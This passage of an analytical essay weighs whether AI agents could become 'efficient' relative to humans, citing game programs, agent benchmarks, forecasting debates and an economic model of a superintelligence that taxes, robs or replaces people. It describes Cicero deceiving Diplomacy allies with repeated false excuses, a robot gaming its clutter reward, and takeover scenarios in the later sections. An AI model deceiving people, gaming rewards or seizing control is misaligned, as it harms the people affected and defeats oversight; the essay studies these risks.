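They also don't show whether a debater reviewing the AI's replies before they were sent could have improved them. At human speed the two sides were equally persuasive, so each may have written the better message in some conversations. If so, an editor who could tell which message was better would have been more persuasive than either. At full speed, the editor would seldom think of a better reply before the AI sent its own.

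### Strategies people had missed

Mathematics has a clear case of a machine finding a plan that people had missed. In October 2026, an OpenAI model found a method for 3-SAT that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which computer scientists had used as a working assumption for about 25 years. They had a motive to look for such a method, since any of them could have made their name by publishing it. The method is useless in practice, but on large enough inputs it takes fewer steps than researchers had thought possible.

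This result shows that people were not efficient relative to the AI, since the AI could name a better method than any of theirs, but it doesn't show that the AI was efficient relative to people. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an elementary mistake from the same month. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Mathematicians can check a sign even in a proof that nearly all of them might be unable to find.

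*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built or studied them. One concerns Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017. Players usually bet less than the pot, or a little more, but Libratus sometimes bet thousands of dollars to win a pot of one or two hundred. Professionals had mostly not considered making such bets because they associated them with bad players, but they have since adopted them.

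The match also came closer than most to a test of efficiency. The professionals had money at stake, and at the end of each day the developers gave them a record of every hand Libratus had held, including hands that a poker player would normally keep hidden. They still lost, but they had only one match in which to look for a weakness, which gave them far less practice than the program that found one in KataGo.

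Other accounts involve Diplomacy, a board game in which players control European powers, form alliances and reveal their moves simultaneously. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version without conversation. As Germany, it often built a navy instead of an army, which left its western border open to France. Most players controlling France didn't attack, because they thought a naval Germany was no threat. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped Meta develop a related program, thinks he could improve his average results by copying this opening, but he avoids it because he hates the thought of ruining a game he would otherwise have done well in.

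Zijlstra's safer opening doesn't correct the program's play. Suppose a bold opening scores 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise, while a cautious one always scores 40. A player who wants steady results should choose the cautious one, but a program that maximises its average score should choose the bold one, which averages 50. An observer can find an error in Diplodocus's choice only by judging it by the program's goal instead of his own.

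The same rule applies when a system does something its designers never wanted. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible, so it hides things in the wrong cupboards. Its owner can easily think of a better way to tidy the house, but may not be able to think of a better way to reduce visible clutter. The designer chose the wrong reward. An agent can be efficient and still do a job very badly from its owner's point of view.

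People could see the limits of some of the strategies. Cicero, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy with conversation, had a filter that blocked messages that would harm its position, so it often sent nothing when it was about to do something an ally would dislike. On the next turn it would apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time. Allies usually forgave this the first time, but it stopped working when Cicero repeated it with the same player. Anyone who noticed the repetition could have suggested a different excuse.

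Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often AI systems find strategies people missed, or how often they overlook ones people would have seen.

### Research tasks where people still step in

Real projects provide better evidence of the mistakes people still notice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help.

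| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the improvement since March doesn't measure ability alone.

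When an agent fails at a task a person could finish in three hours, that person could presumably have suggested a better action at some point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more direct evidence. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Not every intervention corrects an error, though. A researcher who says "use the newer dataset" may know something the agent could not have found out, or may have changed her mind about what she wants. Neither case counts against the agent on the same-evidence reading of efficiency. An intervention does count against the agent if she points out that it has been testing its program on the program's training data, because the agent could have noticed this itself. OpenAI's figure includes both kinds of intervention.

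In interviews, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers mostly criticised their agents' judgement. They complained about the agents' sense of what is worth pursuing and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

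According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. This may be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. A decision about what to study also takes far fewer words than the code that follows from it.

By a slightly different measure, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Such figures may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

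Business decisions can make an agent's errors easier to see because the goal is clearly profit. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. Almost anyone could have seen that it should buy the drinks and sell them to the customer. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the example shows what kind of mistake to look for but doesn't indicate how often current systems make it.

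### When people and AI work together

An AI is not efficient relative to a person who reliably improves its choices. But a person whose changes make the choices worse overall has not shown that the AI is efficient, because they may have caught real errors and done more harm by changing choices that were already good.

To illustrate this with the diagnosis figures, suppose again that the physician would be right in six of the 17 cases the AI gets wrong, and wrong in 53 of the 83 it gets right. A physician who overrode the AI at every disagreement would reduce its accuracy from 83% to 36%. A physician with the same medical knowledge, but better able to tell when to use it, might correctly override the AI in three of the six cases and never override it wrongly, which would raise accuracy to 86%.

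Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to outperform both partners when the human was the better one, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between given options, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more promise.

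These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems in them were far weaker than those of 2026. Few people would call those systems efficient, yet human help often made their results worse. This is strong evidence that when a human and an AI do poorly together, the cause can be bad teamwork rather than a lack of errors for the human to correct.

Newer results depend a lot on how people and AI systems work together. In the chest X-ray study by Alur and colleagues, doctors improved on the algorithms when the researchers used a formula to determine when to rely on the doctors' judgement. Experts did not improve on the best model in the new-ventures contest, where the researchers averaged the predictions. At OpenAI, people step in while the work is under way and can see what the agent has done so far. OpenAI's report doesn't compare matched tasks with and without interventions, so it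 can't show how much they help, but researchers with their own projects at stake have little reason to interrupt an agent that is doing well.

In the persuasion study, people learned from the AI rather than the reverse. After coaching, debaters knew roughly what the AI would do but could not type fast enough to do it. Although they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

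### Why separate skills don't add up to a long plan

An agent might be better than people at medicine, persuasion and programming and still make poor plans that involve all three. Tests of these skills measure performance on tasks that somebody else has chosen and isolated from the rest of the world. A planner also has to decide which tasks to take on, in what order, and what to give up in one for the sake of another.

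The persuasion experiments show how a choice that is excellent in its own domain can be a mistake in a larger plan. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but a campaign that held all its conversations ten months before a vote would have wasted most of its effort. A campaign manager could improve that plan by moving the conversations closer to polling day.

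Accuracy raises a similar problem. Participants hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were false, so an agent that tried to win each conversation would gain little by checking its facts. In an election, rival campaigns and journalists would check them, and one exposed falsehood might lose a campaign more support than a thousand conversations had won. An agent with a good understanding of politics would take this into account. The experiments can't show whether current systems would, because each contest ended after one conversation and included no rivals.

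Multiplying an agent's success rates on shorter tasks can underestimate its success on a longer one if it has a chance to recover from mistakes. If a four-to-eight-hour research task were two shorter tasks in a row, and success at one had no bearing on the other, OpenAI's agents would have finished about 21% of them in October (0.46 × 0.46). They finished 35%. The agents may be able to notice and repair their own early mistakes, or researchers may give them longer tasks only when those look suitable.

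But recovery depends on feedback, which comes late in many long plans. A failed test reveals a program's error within seconds. A company that enters the wrong market may not find out for two years, and even then its managers may disagree about whether the product, the price or the timing was to blame. Hackenburg and colleagues could compare thousands of conversations to learn what works, but a political party gets only one result from each national election. An agent can practise in simulations, as the Diplomacy programs did, but a simulation may leave out the weakness that matters.

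A critic of a long plan also has an easier job than its author. Suppose a plan involves 50 decisions, each with an independent 2% chance of an error that a careful human reader could identify. A 98% success rate would be excellent in most tests of a single skill, but the chance that the plan contains at least one such error is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. To get this chance below 5%, the planner would have to reduce its error rate to about one decision in a thousand.

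Many of these errors would be harmless, because a good plan has reserves and alternatives. Overpaying for office space wastes some money, but an agent that forgets to renew the licence its business depends on may lose the whole business. A human reading the plan also has to find the error among 49 sound decisions, some of which will look wrong to anyone less able than the planner.

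## What could keep an agent from becoming efficient in every domain?

When a human corrects an agent, the reason may be an argument, a rule of thumb or a feel for the situation developed over years. In each case, a brain arrived at it by processing evidence, and a machine could in principle process the same evidence at least as well. If so, an agent that keeps learning should eventually be able to make every such correction itself, leaving no mistakes for humans to spot. This argument extends Yudkowsky's hydrogen example, in which the machine repeats the human's reasoning and adjusts its estimate, to everything people know how to do.

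Some obstacles, such as the unpredictability of the weather, affect humans and machines alike. They limit what an efficient agent could achieve, but they don't help anyone correct its mistakes. Other obstacles, such as facts that local people know but have never written down, mainly affect the agent and could leave humans with an advantage.

### Where human thinking runs out

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) reviewed research on human experts to judge how far machines could surpass them. Experts seldom compare options one by one. A fire officer recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. If the situation is unfamiliar, she runs a mental simulation, for example by imagining where to attach a rescue harness and whether it would injure the wearer.

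The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. People with less expertise named two factors and ran no simulation. The professor expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he overestimated the government's willingness to close unproductive plants. A machine could include the government's caution as one of thousands of variables in its model.

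Klein suspects the limit comes from working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Sotala adds that the birth canal and the need for energy restrict the brain's size. It would be a strange coincidence if these biological limits stopped human intelligence at the point where more of it would no longer be useful.

Small improvements in judgement may also make forecasts much more accurate. In Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Some of the best spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others did.

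This is good evidence that machines can become better than people at many kinds of thinking. It is weaker evidence for efficiency, because a better thinker can still miss something that a worse one sees, as KataGo did with its rings of stones.

### Learning a correction in time

An agent may eventually learn every correction people give it and still always have some left to learn, because people keep finding new flaws. Suppose people discover one new flaw in an agent's judgement each month, and the agent needs three months to learn each correction. On an average day, people will know of three flaws that the agent has not yet fixed. Learning twice as fast would only reduce that number to one and a half, so to become efficient, the agent has to find its flaws before people do.

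How quickly an agent can learn depends on feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and psychiatrists, court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon sees the result, while an intelligence analyst may never find out whether she was right. An agent would probably improve most slowly in the second group of professions. But human experts in those fields have also learned little from experience, so many of their corrections to the agent's judgments would be wrong.

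Sotala answers that existing records contain much feedback. Chess players improve by studying a grandmaster's game, guessing each move and checking what the grandmaster played. A machine could study recorded conversations in the same way, without talking to anyone. Language models have since acquired much of their knowledge by predicting the next word in human writing. Records can't teach an agent what nobody recorded, though, and Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments.

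He also thinks no single plan can allow for every contingency. He expects a capable machine to win as good game players do, by responding better than its opponents as the situation changes.

### How chaos limits prediction

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power would do badly at some tasks. Their main reason is that small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems, so even a tiny error in measuring a system's present state eventually ruins the forecast. For example, after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

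Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast the errors grow on a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small distance d:

1. Two paths that are d apart hit the disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The two directions differ by an angle of at least d/R (in radians).
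2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R = 2 × 5/2 = 5. If the error starts at the size of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces it is

5^12 × 10^−10 m = 2.4 cm.

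This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely makes only about four more bounces predictable, since 5^4 = 625. Quantum mechanics also rules out going much beyond atomic precision, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

This unpredictability doesn't help a human correct the agent. When the ball's path can't be predicted, both can only estimate how often it ends up in each place, and an agent that gets these frequencies right is efficient. Chaos can even make efficiency easier. If the best possible forecast of rain on a date six months away is the historical average, a printed almanac can match it. The almanac is efficient on that question without being superhuman, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses.

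The frequencies are not always easy to find. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. Other systems have patterns that people may have missed and a more intelligent machine might discover.

### Planning around chaos

Professional pinball players mostly avoid the disks. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a machine asked to solve a problem would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts that chaos limits what a machine could do, but argues that these limits would not stop it from outsmarting humanity.

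An agent can also adjust its plan along the way. If it could measure the ball's path to a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge the ball, it would need to predict only one bounce ahead, usually with an error of around half a millimetre. Chaos is therefore a bigger problem for plans an agent has to settle in advance than for plans it can revise.

People may be partly chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale, from molecules to societies. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, but researchers don't yet know how much this affects a person's behaviour. If the effect is large, even an agent with an excellent model of a person could not reliably predict or manipulate them over long periods. This would protect people as the die does in the route game, but they still couldn't improve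 the agent's forecasts, because they couldn't predict their own choices either.

### Problems too hard for any computer

Some problems are mathematically impossible for humans and machines to solve. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Other problems have answers that would take too long to find. A 128-bit encryption key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

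Turing's result is a theorem, so no agent can get around it. The limit on finding keys holds only if there is no shortcut, and OpenAI's method for 3-SAT shows that such assumptions can fail. If an agent found a practical shortcut for breaking encryption, the limit would apply only to humans.

### What people on the spot know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that central planners can't run an economy well because no single mind can gather the knowledge they would need. Much of that knowledge is about particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. Such facts change constantly, and official statistics leave them out.

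Hayek thought prices largely solve this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

An agent that tried to be efficient in every domain would lack local knowledge, as central planners do. On the same-evidence reading, a fact the agent has no access to doesn't count against its efficiency, but that fact can still let a dock worker see that the agent's plan will fail. The agent could reduce this disadvantage by collecting information from phones and sensors that no ministry had in 1945, by reading prices as well as anyone, and by hiring people who know the local conditions and letting them decide, as companies do. But prices leave out many details, such as a crane that sticks in cold weather, and the dock worker may not think to mention the crane until it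 has delayed the agent's cargo.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) notes that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its staff have never written it down. Organisations may also refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies, and the law sometimes forbids it. AI systems may therefore have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each organisation. The human advantage should shrink as a system gains experience in a particular workplace, but it may not disappear, because staff also keep learning as customers and equipment change.

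### Better thinking or better data

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used a simple model to argue that an agent can't become much better at prediction just by improving its own program. He was responding to Nick Bostrom's scenario in which a machine repeatedly improves itself until it can take over the world. The model starts from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs:

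P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before the agent sees the data, and P(H | D) is its probability afterwards. P(D | H) is how likely the data would be if H were true, and P(D) is how likely the data are overall. An agent could improve its predictions in four ways.

| What the agent improves | Limit, according to Benthall |
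|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It can't be better than exact |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware sets a maximum |
| Prior | The agent can't improve it by reasoning |
| Data | No fixed limit, but the agent has to get them from the world |

A lack of data can limit even a very intelligent agent. Suppose a medical trial tests a drug that raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55%. The trial needs about 800 patients in each group for this difference to reach two standard errors. If recovery takes six months, the trial takes at least that long, however intelligent the researcher is. A better researcher might find an earlier sign of recovery to measure, but would still have to check that the sign was reliable.

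The model's assumptions are much too weak to support its conclusion. It shows that a calculation can't be better than exact, but not how far present agents are from exactness, so there might be room for enormous improvement. Benthall defines the prior as whatever the agent has not learned from data, so by definition the agent can't learn a better one. But an agent can use old data to discover better ways of learning, then apply them to new problems, where they work like a better prior.

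Benthall's model also leaves out the difficulty of working out what a hypothesis implies. Mathematicians make discoveries without new observations, and the OpenAI model that found the method for 3-SAT did the same. Benthall accepts that his argument is not decisive. His conclusion is also about machines that improve themselves in isolation, but an agent that can read, buy sensors and run experiments has other ways to improve.

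Slow experiments delay humans as well as machines, so they give people an advantage only where people have already done the experiments and the agent can't get the results. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how electric power brought factories few benefits for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Owners had to learn by trial and error that they needed new layouts and ways of organising work. A manager who had lived through those years could have corrected an agent that knew only how electric motors work. When a technology is new to everybody, no human has this kind of experience.

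Practice is also much slower when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because developers could extend the cars' practice to harder conditions only when it was safe.

Misleading data can leave an agent with errors that people find obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A nurse who knew this could have predicted that the tool would tend to underestimate the risk for patients whose sepsis no doctor had noticed yet, a bias that faster hardware would not have removed.

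### A yardstick that rises

Human civilisation includes people's tools, so the thesis's standard rises as those tools improve. An agent could therefore stop being efficient without changing, as KataGo did, if a newer AI system found errors in its plans that no unaided person could find.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. If people can always use a system as good as the agent and add something of their own, the agent will never be efficient relative to them.

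But people can't always improve on what a program suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player working with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. If this were true in every domain, people with a copy of the agent could do no better than choose the agent's own plans. A rising standard can therefore end an agent's efficiency when a better system appears, but it doesn't make efficiency impossible.

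The human standard an agent has to beat also rises only as fast as people adopt new AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since then, but they expect AI to take decades to spread fully through the economy. Slow adoption weakens their comparison between AI and people who use it, because for years an agent might mostly face people who don't use the best tools well.

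A company may also keep its strongest AI system to itself, leaving the agent unable to use it. A second AI may also share the agent's blind spots. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, for example, both misjudge fortresses.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in many domains there is little room to exceed human ability. They see speed as an important human limitation, but think it rarely matters outside games like chess. When a job such as controlling a nuclear reactor does need superhuman speed, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest.

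"AI as Normal Technology" argues that forecasting and persuasion have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody could avoid because the events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to this limit. In 2025 it predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans who work in teams with simple automated tools. It predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems and the best forecasters were nearly tied in 2026, which fits the first prediction so far. The AI's victory over debaters and fundraisers casts doubt on the claim that trained people are close to the limit in persuasion, but it doesn't test the second prediction, since giving away part of a £1 bonus costs people almost nothing.

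*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the general framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves. He ended with the idea of a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI working together, so the comparison is again between AI and people who use it.

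Daniel Reeves agrees that there is little room to improve forecasting. In a study of prediction markets for American football, baseball and film revenues, he and his colleagues found that the markets were only slightly more accurate than simple statistical models. Their typical error was about 3% smaller for sports and 6% smaller for films. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better at it than people in the next few years.

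Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sport is unusually hard to predict because its organisers want it to be. They use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, since nobody would watch if the result were certain. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, professional forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13.

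He then estimated how much better the best possible AI could be. If a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. These figures rest on loose analogies, such as how far chess programs have surpassed grandmasters, so they are closer to guesses than measurements.

Even the lowest figure would be a larger gain than it sounds. Suppose the market gives a 50% probability on many questions, and the AI forecasts 64% on half of them and 36% on the other half. If the AI's forecasts are calibrated, the average probability it gave to the events that happen is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 54%. An average gain of four points can therefore come from an AI whose calibrated forecasts differ from the market's by 14 points on every question.

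If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling, efficiency in forecasting should be easier to reach. Suppose the best Brier score anyone could achieve from the shared evidence is 0.150, and an agent scores 0.155. Nobody using the same evidence could beat that by more than 0.005, so the agent would be close to efficient even if it were no better than a good human forecaster. A low ceiling would also limit what the agent gained from its forecasts.

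Reeves doubts that a low ceiling in forecasting would show much about other domains. He compares that inference to saying that superintelligence can't matter much because no machine will ever beat people at Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things, with forecasting as an exception. An engineer doesn't need to know who will win the next election to design a better engine, and an agent could likewise do much of its planning in domains where the ceiling is high.

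## Do arguments about AI need full efficiency?

Many arguments that use the concept of efficiency need only the weaker assumption that an agent is too capable to miss what a person would think of after five minutes on a problem. An agent could meet this standard and still fall short of efficiency in several domains.

One use of the concept of efficiency is to criticise stories in which a powerful machine overlooks something obvious. A reader on Arbital applies it to films in which the machine loses because it can't understand love or self-sacrifice. Suppose a pilot defeats such a machine by crashing his plane into its power station. An efficient machine would know the same military history as the audience, so it would have thought of this attack, though it might still lose if it had no way to stop the plane.

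The other use is to test the hope that a machine with no concern for people would treat them well because doing so served its goals. The earlier rule about plans X and Y applies here, with cooperation as plan X. If a person can find an option that would serve the machine's goals better, the hope is doubtful.

### A superintelligence that taxes people

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses economic theories about bandits and autocrats to argue for such a hope. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own. He then weakens the people's position step by step and works out what the superintelligence would do.

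| People's position | What the agent does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Their government can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing theft costs people less than putting up with it |
| They can't punish the agent but can move to a rival's territory | Takes only part of the zinc | The agent is patient enough |
| One agent rules and they can't leave | Taxes them | The agent is patient enough |
| The agent has only one chance to take zinc | Pays in advance for future zinc | The agent is somewhat patient |

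The case of a single ruler relies on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an "encompassing interest". A ruler who takes everything this year gives people little reason to produce anything next year, so he may gain more from a moderate tax.

Let S be what the agent gets by stealing everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year if it does so, and T what it gets each year from taxes. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value the agent now places on a unit of zinc that arrives a year later. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The agent prefers to tax if

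δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, δ has to be at least 60/90, or two thirds.

If the agent has only one chance to take zinc, people can produce just enough for themselves. An agent that wants more has to pay people before they produce it. It will pay if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as what it could gain by ignoring them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the agent nor leave, and that the agent is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because a machine with backups has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term, as some safety researchers suggest, could make a powerful system more predatory by making it impatient.

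### An option the model leaves out

The single ruler in Thompson's model can trade, tax or steal, but a person can easily suggest another option, such as seizing the mines and running them with machines. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes the general point using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating. An agent doesn't have to play this game if it can take the other player apart and use the atoms.

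To add this option to the numerical example, suppose the agent takes all 100 units in the first year and spends the equivalent of 300 on machines, which produce 60 units in each later year. The table shows what each policy is worth to the agent.

| Discount factor | Tax | Steal | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −140 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 290 | 940 |

With these figures, patience protects people only when δ is between about 0.67 and 0.92, where the agent taxes them. A less patient agent steals from them, and a more patient one replaces them with machines. A sufficiently patient agent will build the machines, whatever they cost, if they yield more each year than the tax does. Thompson is optimistic because a superintelligence would have a very long future to consider, but here that is a reason for concern. His warning about short-term preferences is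 also weaker, because an agent that cared only about this year would not invest in replacing anyone.

Thompson has a partial answer in the theory of comparative advantage. Even if the agent could mine zinc better than people, its processors might be more valuable working on interstellar engineering, so it would gain by leaving the mining to people. But the agent could build simple mining robots instead of using its best processors, and would then compare a human miner with the robots it could run on the same land and energy. Farmers made a similar comparison between horses and tractors, and most stopped keeping working horses, although the horses could still pull a plough.

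The paper's historical examples leave out this comparison because the rulers in them, such as feudal lords, had no substitute for their subjects and could not manufacture one.

The model's other cases also have gaps that a person can find. If people flee to a rival agent, the zinc deposits stay behind, so the first agent might lose only the miners. Thompson recognises that the agents might collude, which would leave people trapped. When the agent pays in advance, it could pay with machinery, wait until people have produced the zinc, and then take both. The model allows the agent to seize goods only if people break their promise. People could partly protect themselves by asking for payment in food or something else they would use up before the zinc was ready.

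Naming these options does not prove that the agent would choose them. A person can see that replacing people is possible without knowing what resources it would take, and if robots yielded only 30 units a year, the agent would do better to keep taxing. Neither Thompson nor his critics can yet calculate the resources needed, so they can't determine which future contains the most paperclips, which is the question behind Arbital's time-machine metaphor.

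Part of Thompson's argument therefore holds. An agent that is powerful and indifferent to people will not necessarily take everything, and an efficient agent would keep people working for as long as that served its goals best. This could apply to an early superintelligence that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories. But this would protect people only while the agent needed them, and a patient agent would have reason to end that dependence. Thompson accepts that people's welfare in his last case would be far from ideal.

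### Better in every way, or only in some

These criticisms require only that the agent think of mining zinc itself, which is a much weaker assumption than efficiency in every domain.

The Arbital commenter who defended the comparison between AI and corporations also makes a general objection along these lines. The archived comments are unsigned, but the objector is probably Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the person who replies is probably Yudkowsky. Christiano (2015) argued with Yudkowsky under his own name on a different Arbital page, but this doesn't establish who wrote the unsigned exchange.

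The objector has seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depend on epistemic efficiency. Most concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways. Neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI seems to change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. Efficiency would be enough to produce many interesting effects, but almost none require it. For example, a system that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if it writes bad poetry.

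The objector allows one exception, that being smarter in every way is a real threshold for how hard it is "for humans to do anything useful". But an efficient agent may still have a use for human labour, even though it has none for human advice. Thompson's agent, for example, might want the zinc a miner digs up even if it had nothing to learn from the miner.

The objector adds that assuming an agent is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to cut costs. Any graduate would know that the managers don't want it to close the emergency department. If the system is at least as good as a graduate at predicting what people want, its designers can try to make it act on that knowledge. A system excellent at finance but poor at understanding people might close the department without realising anyone would object.

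In a similar unsigned comment on Arbital's list of advanced agent properties, a reader points out that Yudkowsky himself often describes safety problems as hard precisely for agents that are not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour. The reader accuses him of switching between discussing extremely powerful agents and discussing agents that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and recommends controls that work across a wide range of agent abilities.

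The reply to the objector defends efficiency as a basic idea that is useful in argument. Enough cognitive power would plausibly produce it, and market prices and game programs are easily understood precedents. The idea of efficiency also gives a short answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will choose an obviously poor plan, and it helps distinguish a superintelligence from a corporation. But the reply concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

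The reply then goes too far in the other direction by saying that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant, because it could not even play superhuman chess. But Stockfish plays superhuman chess and still misjudges fortresses that beginners recognise. The claim holds only if efficiency is measured against an ordinary player who can't find the program's mistakes. The rest of the reply is compatible with the objection. Appealing to efficiency is a quick way to challenge a claim that a machine will fail to think of something, but an argument that a machine is dangerous usually doesn't need it.

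### Winning with visible flaws

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* concludes that an AI system could defeat humanity despite flaws that people can see. Its author expects that a system better than people at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy, could take over the world.

This is right insofar as a flaw matters only if it affects the contest. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions while trying to gain control of a country, and people can see that 20 of them are mistakes. If 19 waste money and one reveals where the agent's computers are, only that one gives people much of a chance, and only if they notice it in time and can reach the computers.

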